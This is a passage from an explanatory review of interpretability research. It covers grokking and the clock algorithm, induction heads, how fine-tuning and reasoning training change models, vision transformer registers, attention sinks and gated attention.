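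Poor recall can explain why convolution models without attention fall behind transformers, but not why a hybrid in *Zoology* outperformed one. The hybrid, a 351-million-parameter convolution model with full attention in three layers, had an overall perplexity of 8.59, better than the transformer's 9.44, and needed 18% less computation. On recall tokens the two were almost equal, at 1.95 and 1.98. The hybrid's advantage came from the other tokens, where its perplexity was 8.91 and the transformer's was 10.62.

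Engineers had found hybrid designs by other means before researchers explained them in these studies. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues note that earlier work had shown hybrids were effective without explaining why they needed attention, and Zamba2 came before the analysis by Bick and colleagues.

Bick and colleagues suggest placing attention near the middle of a hybrid trained from scratch, because the gather and aggregate heads were near the middle of the networks they studied. These heads were in layers 16 and 17 of 32 in Llama and Llamba, and layers 35 and 36 of 64 in Falcon-Mamba. When converting a transformer into a hybrid, they suggest keeping attention in the layers that contain its strongest aggregate heads. They leave the best placement as an open question, which researchers could test by training hybrids with the same number of attention layers in different positions and comparing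 their recall.

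## What training adds to a network

Two versions of one network have mostly matching parts, unlike a transformer and an SSM. If the later version is better, training may have built a new mechanism or improved an existing one. A new mechanism is easiest to see in a network small enough for researchers to work out its whole algorithm.

### Learning to add on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever a sum reaches 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Its test accuracy then rose to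 nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The finished network adds numbers in the way a clock adds hours. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30°, so going 3 hours past 10 o'clock means adding 90° to 300°. The total, 390°, points the same way as 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$ and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It combines two numbers using the identities

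$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb$$

and then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, the first identity gives $0.5\times 0-(-0.866)\times 1=0.866$ and the second gives $(-0.866)\times 0+0.5\times 1=0.5$. The answer 1 scores $0.866\times0.866+0.5\times0.5=1$, the highest possible score. The answer 2 scores 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock from 1, scores −1.

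If the 113 numbers were in order around one circle, neighbours would be only about 3° apart, and the right answer would score 1 while the next number scored 0.998. The network avoids this near-tie by adding up the scores from five circles. Each circle has $w=2\pi k/113$ with a different value of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 or 52), which puts neighbouring numbers much further apart. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about −2.

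Nanda and colleagues found these circles in the weights and then tested whether the network depended on them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the components outside the algorithm were slightly hurting performance. The formula also accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits, which makes this an unusually complete explanation of a trained network.

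### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network using two measures. Restricted loss is the error when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it is low if the clock algorithm works on its own. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it is low if memorised answers are enough.

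| Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | What the network is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls | Memorising the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises | Building the clock algorithm |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Removing the memorised answers |

Training loss was also flat in the middle period, so someone watching only the usual curves would have thought nothing was happening for 8,000 epochs. Two versions of the network saved during that period could have equally poor test scores even though one had almost finished building the algorithm. The sudden improvement in test scores came later, while the network was discarding what it had memorised.

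Weight decay seems to drive this process, because the clock algorithm works with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks never generalised. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared, and training and test loss fell together.

These measures are less useful for predicting what a new network will do. Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, so they could calculate restricted and excluded loss only after training, using saved versions of the network. They also could not predict when the jump would come. For a large language model, researchers would first have to find out which mechanism to look for.

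### Other algorithms for the same task

A network can add perfectly without the clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They fixed the attention weights in one network so that attention couldn't respond to the input. This network also placed numbers on circles, but it worked with the midpoint between the two numbers' positions.

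On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3 o'clock, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6. The midpoint of 8 and 10, which also add up to 6 on a clock, lies on the same line on the other side of the centre. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm. It has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The score for an answer is

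$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

and the first factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, this formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network uses several circles, which compensates for the weakness because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

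Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention weights could respond to the input. Networks with strong attention usually learned the clock algorithm, and those with weak attention the pizza algorithm. This makes sense because the clock algorithm has to multiply two inputs, which attention can do, whereas the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which an MLP layer can easily compute. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock algorithm. Many networks learned neither algorithm, and only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles at all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) nevertheless claims that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies these different solutions.

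A simple algorithm can also look complicated when researchers analyse it in the wrong terms. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found networks that used every frequency and seemed to lack the neat structure found for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the structure appears once the numbers are reordered. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since $3^2$ gives 2 and $3^3$ gives 6, the product of 2 and 6 is $3^{2+3}=3^5$, which gives 5. The network multiplies two numbers by adding their exponents.

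### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models also improve suddenly during training. They usually predict the later tokens in a text better than the early ones, because they have more context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured this in-context learning by subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in transformers with at least two layers. At 0.4, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period.

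The timing suggests a connection, but something else that developed at the same time could have caused both changes. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to let every head blend each token's key with the previous token's key, so that an induction head no longer needed an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they had not done before, and deeper models developed it sooner.

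The strongest evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning comes from removing them, which Olsson and colleagues did only in models with up to six layers. This eliminated almost all in-context learning in models without MLP layers. It also clearly reduced in-context learning in models with MLP layers, but they regard this as only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in these models.

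The researchers didn't ablate their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence for those models is mainly correlational. Some induction heads in the largest model could do more than copy. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the kinds of word before it. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the same pattern. These findings make it plausible that induction heads account for much of the in-context learning in large models, but they don't measure how much.

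In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after seeing ten worked examples of a task in its prompt. To find the function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then inserted each head's average output from intact prompts and checked whether the right answer became more likely.

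Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly separate, but many heads of one kind also behave a little like the other. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the strongest function vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as little as when they removed random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

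Much of the conflict with the earlier study comes from its measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues' ablation results therefore still hold for small models and for their own measure. But their larger claim, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, doesn't hold for few-shot accuracy in the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

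The order in which the heads develop helps explain why timing was misleading. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about that time. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them had started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found no function vector heads that turned into induction heads. They suggest that induction makes the more complex function vector mechanism easier to learn. If so, induction heads could be important for training a good model but contribute little once it is trained. Researchers could test this by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function vector heads still appear.

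To study how induction heads form, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues held chosen activations fixed throughout training and identified three smaller circuits that have to work together (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024). Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that, in a simplified transformer, the time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025).

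### Fine-tuning that improves existing parts

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has many mechanisms, so an improvement needn't come from a new one. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how training on arithmetic made a model better at keeping track of objects. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model has to complete with "apple".

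Researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task in Llama-7B. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, mean-ablating all the others.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing further | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
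| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. In the two arithmetic models, the original circuit alone outperformed the whole of Llama-7B, so the same heads had become more effective.

The heads do the same job in all four models. Some find the box's position in the list, and others pass this position to the end of the prompt, where a last group uses it to fetch the object. Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying activations between prompts with different boxes and objects. For example, copying the position from a prompt that asks about the third box into one that asks about the first should make the model name the third object in the second prompt's list. Copying activations from the heads for position had this effect in the base and fine-tuned models.

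To find which step had improved, the researchers ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt, then replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama-7B with the outputs of the same heads in the fine-tuned model. Because the prompt was the same, any improvement had to come from the fine-tuning. Replacing the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the arithmetic models. Replacing the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped considerably. The replacement worked because the two models' activations were still similar enough after fine-tuning for Llama-7B to use those of the fine-tuned model.

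The fetching heads may not produce the whole gain themselves, because their patched outputs also carry improvements from earlier parts of the fine-tuned model. Copying only these heads' weights into Llama-7B would separate their contribution from those earlier improvements. The claim that fine-tuning improves the "same circuit" also needs qualifying, because when Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the original 72. Fine-tuning had apparently added more heads that do the same jobs. The experiment also doesn't explain why training on arithmetic improved performance on the box task.

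### What reasoning training teaches

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, raise the same issue on a larger scale. They do much better at mathematics than the base models they are trained from. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a base model could already carry out the individual steps, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach.

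They first trained a small sparse autoencoder on each reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence, and used its latents as categories of reasoning step. The final sets had 5 to 15 categories. In one model, about 93% of the latents reappeared when they retrained the autoencoder with a different random seed, compared with the 30% reported for much larger autoencoders. For each category, they then trained a steering vector that pushed the base model towards predicting the reasoning model's next token.

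The base model then generated answers to new problems. Whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the researchers used its activations to identify which category of step was needed and added the matching vector to the base model's activations. They then calculated how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed.

The largest model trained purely by reinforcement learning scored 95.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its base model scored 61.1% without steering and 81.8% with it, so steering recovered $20.7/34.7$, or about 60%, of the gap. The table gives the results for all nine pairs. The distilled models learned by imitating reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B had both kinds of training.

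| Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered, GSM8K | Gap recovered, MATH500 | Gap recovered, other MATH problems | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% | 107% | 5–7% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% | 88% | 5–9% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% | 49% | 6–7% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% | 12% |
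| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distilled | −3% | 6% | −9% | 12–16% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distilled | −3% | 1% | −6% | 13–18% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distilled | 22% | 18% | 15% | 13–15% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distilled | 32% | 15% | 13% | 23–24% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29% | 14% | 16% | 22–29% |

Steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning, while changing only about 5–12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but this matches their results only if QwQ-32B is included, since the four distilled models alone average between 8% and 9%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, whereas distillation teaches it new steps.

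The choice of step matters. For two of the models, steering with a random category cut the average recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. But the reasoning model makes that choice at every point, so the base model never has to decide how to proceed by itself. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions can't pass it the answers, but counting steered tokens doesn't rule this out. A choice among 15 categories can carry up to 3.9 bits, so 50 steered tokens could in principle carry nearly 200 bits, more than enough for a numerical answer. Such a code is unlikely, though, because the vectors represent broad kinds of step.

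### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Venhoff and colleagues cite other work that also found that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies patterns from the original training. They cite Gandhi and colleagues (2025) for the opposite hypothesis, that reasoning models may acquire entirely new abilities. Venhoff and colleagues' own results don't rule this out. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, steering recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap on the two harder sets of problems. The rest of the gap could come from steps the base model didn't have, or from steps it had but the vectors failed to produce.

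Venhoff and colleagues accept that low recovery in the distilled models might also reflect poor vectors rather than new mechanisms. All four models trained purely by reinforcement learning come from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all the tests were in mathematics. Longer training or other subjects might give a different result.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a base model can carry out each one but chooses the right step only 30% of the time. It would solve the problem in about six of every million attempts ($0.3^{10}$), while a model trained to choose correctly could solve it nearly every time. To a user this is a new ability, although the base model could already carry out every step. Failing hundreds of attempts therefore wouldn't show that a base model lacked the mechanisms for these steps.

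A better test would apply the steering method to problems that the reasoning model solves reliably but the base model never solves, even in many attempts. If the base model solved them with steering, it must already have had the necessary steps. If steering failed, researchers could copy activations from the reasoning model into the base model, as Prakash and colleagues did with the boxes, to look for the part that lets the reasoning model solve them.

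## Redesigning a network after finding a defect inside it

The designers of Based improved on earlier models without looking inside a trained network. Orgad and colleagues say that better architectures still come largely from trial and error, and that interpretability could narrow which changes are worth trying. An example supports their view only if researchers first found a problem inside a network and then improved the design by fixing that problem. Three well-known cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

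### Image filters

In 2012, a convolutional network won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The right class was missing from its five best guesses for 16.4% of images, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image, and each filter responds where the pixels match its pattern. The winner's first-layer filters were 11 pixels wide and moved four pixels at a time, a distance called the stride.

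In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) looked at what the filters had learned. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so anyone can display their weights as small pictures. For a later layer, they kept one activation, set the layer's other activations to zero and ran the network's operations backwards to find the pixels that had produced it.

Zeiler and Fergus found that the first-layer filters detected very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, a false pattern caused by sampling too coarsely. For example, stripes that repeat every five pixels seem to repeat every 20 if you look at only every fourth pixel. Zeiler and Fergus blamed the stride for the aliasing. They reduced the stride to two pixels and the filter width to seven, and the aliasing disappeared from the pictures.

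With these changes, a single network's error on validation images fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. Five of the redesigned networks combined had a test error of 15.3%, compared with 16.4% for five of the original design. Adding a network with larger middle layers to the combination lowered the error to 14.8%, the best published result at the time.

Zeiler and Fergus clearly found the defect before redesigning the network, but it is less clear that the gain shows their diagnosis was right. They changed the filter size and the stride together, and their network also had dense connections in some middle layers where the original had sparse ones. Halving the stride makes each filter produce about four times as many outputs, which might have helped even if aliasing had not been a problem. The backward projection is also similar to guided backpropagation, which later failed the sanity checks for heat maps.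 Because the projection passes back through the same wide stride, it could have added some of the false pattern itself. The gap in the first-layer filters is more certain because it is visible in the weights.

An engineer trying out filter sizes and strides would probably have found the same improvement, since there are few sensible values. But one training run took about 12 days, so it helped to know where to look. Zeiler and Fergus also tried six versions of the old network with layers resized or removed, and none had an error below 18.1%. But enlarging three middle layers of the new network cut its error from 16.5% to 16.0%, although they had seen nothing wrong with those layers.

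### Spare tokens for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images, did well on most tasks but badly with LOST, a method that finds objects from a network's internal features. This was surprising because its predecessor, DINO, had worked well with LOST. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models and found that about 2% of DINOv2's tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers usually appeared in plain background patches that looked like their neighbours.

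Darcet and colleagues used probes to find out what the outliers contained. A probe could identify a normal token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. Outliers were much more useful for classifying the whole image. On a set of aircraft photographs, a classifier given one outlier was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% when given one normal token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image, and losing the patches' own content.

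They therefore trained new networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that didn't correspond to any part of the image. The outliers disappeared from the patches, and DINOv2 became much better at finding objects. Gains on other tasks were small, with ImageNet accuracy rising from 84.3% to 84.8%. A language model called Memory Transformer had already used extra tokens in 2020 to improve translation. The diagnosis was useful mainly because it showed which task should improve, since someone testing registers on image classification alone might have dismissed them.

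Training a new network changes more than the outliers, so it can't show precisely what caused the gain. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) ran a better test by editing networks that were already trained. In OpenCLIP, which matches images with text, they found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer seemed to create the outliers. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a token of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero at every other token. This moved the outlier to the chosen token. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

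Jiang and colleagues then added one blank token and moved the outliers there. The table shows how often LOST located an object correctly in a standard set of photographs. The two groups used different versions of the networks, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Network and study | No register | Trained registers | Register added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues | 35.3% | 55.4% | not tested |
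| DINOv2, Jiang and colleagues | 32.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% |
| OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues | 38.8% | 37.1% | not tested |
| OpenCLIP, Jiang and colleagues | 30.8% | not tested | 30.9% |

For DINOv2, moving the outliers recovered about 90% of the gain from trained registers without changing any weights. This is strong evidence that outliers in the image patches were causing the poor results. In OpenCLIP, removing them from the patches made little difference, so they weren't the problem there. Setting the neurons to zero cut OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the network still needs the outliers somewhere.

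The purpose of the outliers is less clear. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that registers act as fixed biases, constants that are the same for every image, rather than as storage. But a classifier given only the register added by Jiang and colleagues reached 84.5% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for one given a central patch, so the register must contain some information about the image. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the network uses that information, and the improvement in finding objects would fit either explanation.

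### Why attention goes to the first token

Language models have a similar quirk. An attention head turns the tokens' scores into weights with softmax, the exponential formula given earlier. The weights always add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. If 100 tokens all score 0, each gets a weight of 1%, and the head copies a mixture of everything. If the first token scores 7 instead, it gets about 92%. If the information the head copies from that token is close to zero, the head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call a token that absorbs unneeded attention this way an attention sink. The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it.

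*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed how much language models depend on the first tokens of a text. When Llama-2-13B processed a book with only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity was 5,158 once the first tokens had dropped out. When the first four tokens were kept along with the most recent 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters much more than their meaning.

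Sinks usually occur together with massive activations, a few extremely large values in the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found at most four of them among about 40,000 activations at one layer, the largest about 10,000 times the median. Attention concentrated on the tokens that contained them. Setting the four to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%. The model therefore needs these activations even though they carry almost no information about the text, which zero ablation alone wouldn't have revealed.

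Massive activations cause numerical errors. Engineers often store activations as 8-bit integers to save memory. If the largest activation is 2,000, the possible values are about 16 apart, and a typical activation of 0.2 rounds to zero. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), activations in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold, which produced infinite values.

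### Failures on repeated words

The mechanism behind attention sinks can also make a model malfunction. When a user asks a language model to repeat one word many times, it may start writing unrelated text, and ChatGPT has revealed memorised training data this way. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues traced the fault to the way a model recognises its first token (*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, 2025).

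In LLaMA-2, heads in the first layer attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, and this marks it as the first. A neuron in a later layer responds to the mark by adding very large values to the token, which turns it into an attention sink. In a long run of "poem poem poem", a token can attend to almost nothing but copies of itself, so the first layer can't distinguish it from a token on its own. The model then treats many of the repeated words as first tokens too, and they attract far too much attention. The effect appeared after about 1,000 repetitions in LLaMA-2 and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

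When Yona and colleagues ablated the neurons they thought were responsible, the unusually large values shrank for both the first token and the repeated words. Different attention heads handle different groups of tokens, so their explanation also predicted that a sequence of different tokens from one group would confuse the model. The fragments "Sch Com", for example, produced unusually large values without any repetition. A filter that blocks repeated words, the obvious fix without looking inside the model, would miss such cases.

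Their repair holds one neuron at its ordinary value for every token except the first, so the normal sink remains. In their examples, the repaired model no longer broke down, but they don't report how often the repair works. They describe the repair's effect on five benchmarks as negligible. That is fair for LLaMA-2, where no score changed by more than a percentage point, but Mistral 7B scored slightly lower on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Some repeated words never trigger the fault, and nobody has explained how it leads a model to reveal training data.

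### Gated attention

A more general solution is to give each head another way to add nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, did this with a gate after the attention step. If $Y$ is a head's output and $X$ is the current token's activation before attention, the gated output is

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW)$$

where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A head can now switch itself off by setting the gate close to 0, without sending its attention to the first token.

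The researchers, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants in models of 1.7 and 15 billion parameters. The table shows results for the larger model after training on 400 billion tokens. The last column gives each variant's reduction in perplexity as a share of the best gate's.

| Variant | Attention on first token | Average largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU | Share of best gain |
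|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.8% | – |
| Gate after attention | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.8% | 100% |
| Same, one gate value per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.1% | 88% |
| Same, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.1% | 85% |
| Gate on the values before attention | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.2% | 78% |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.1% | 48% |
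| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.0% | 41% |

The gate almost eliminated the attention sink and improved the model, but removing the sink can't account for the whole improvement. A version of the gate that can't go below 0.5 left the sink almost intact and still produced nearly half of the gain in perplexity. A version shared by all heads produced 85% of that gain, although 30% of attention still went to the first token.

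Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's nonlinearity, which is unrelated to sinks. An attention head applies one matrix to make the values and another to its output. With nothing nonlinear between them, the two are equivalent to a single, more limited matrix. A gate between them removes this limitation. Placing the gate after the second matrix barely lowered perplexity (to 6.017), while a simple normalisation step between the two matrices, with no gate, lowered it to 5.847. Extra parameters don't explain the gain, because adding the same number through more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

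The gate's largest benefit was on long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained the smaller model on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then adjusted how it encoded position so that it could read 128,000. On RULER, a test of long-text ability, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated one 31.7. Before the adjustment, the two had scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5). The researchers suspect that the ungated model's sinks didn't adapt to the change, but say they have no rigorous explanation. A test at 128,000 tokens of the variants that keep a sink would show whether this suspicion is right.

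The gate also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, one ungated model failed to train at all, while its gated equivalent did well. Massive activations seemed a likely cause of the instability, so Qiu and colleagues limited how much each layer could add to the residual stream. An ungated model still failed to train properly, so large values in the residual stream can't be the only cause.

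These experiments also help test whether massive activations cause sinks. The gate on the values cut massive activations by almost 90% but left much of the sink, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another experiment that suppressed massive activations while sinks persisted. Both results count against *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), which argues that massive activations cause sinks and softmax does not. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), models of up to a billion parameters didn't develop sinks when their attention weights no longer had to add up to 1, as softmax requires, which supports the view that softmax causes sinks.

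Other groups have since tested gates. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that gates that respond to the current activation eliminated sinks, while fixed gates didn't. This fits the idea that a sink is a makeshift gate. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that gating reduced both sinks and massive activations in a 410-million-parameter model. However, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that removing sinks completely made performance worse, while moderately weakening them improved it. These results may be compatible, because a model trained with a gate has a replacement for the sink.

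Qiu and colleagues found an improvement before they could explain it. They had noticed that gates helped in other architectures for reasons nobody had isolated, so they tried gates in many positions and then looked inside the models to see why some worked better. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) had already arrived at gated attention by starting from an internal finding. It traced extreme activations to attention heads that training had pushed toward adding nothing, and proposed a gate so that engineers could store activations as 8-bit integers. Models with the gate had much smaller extreme values and performed about as well as before, or sometimes better. The 2023 diagnosis would have been a good reason to try a gate in a large language model, but finding the best position and the large gain on long texts took the wider search by Qiu and colleagues.
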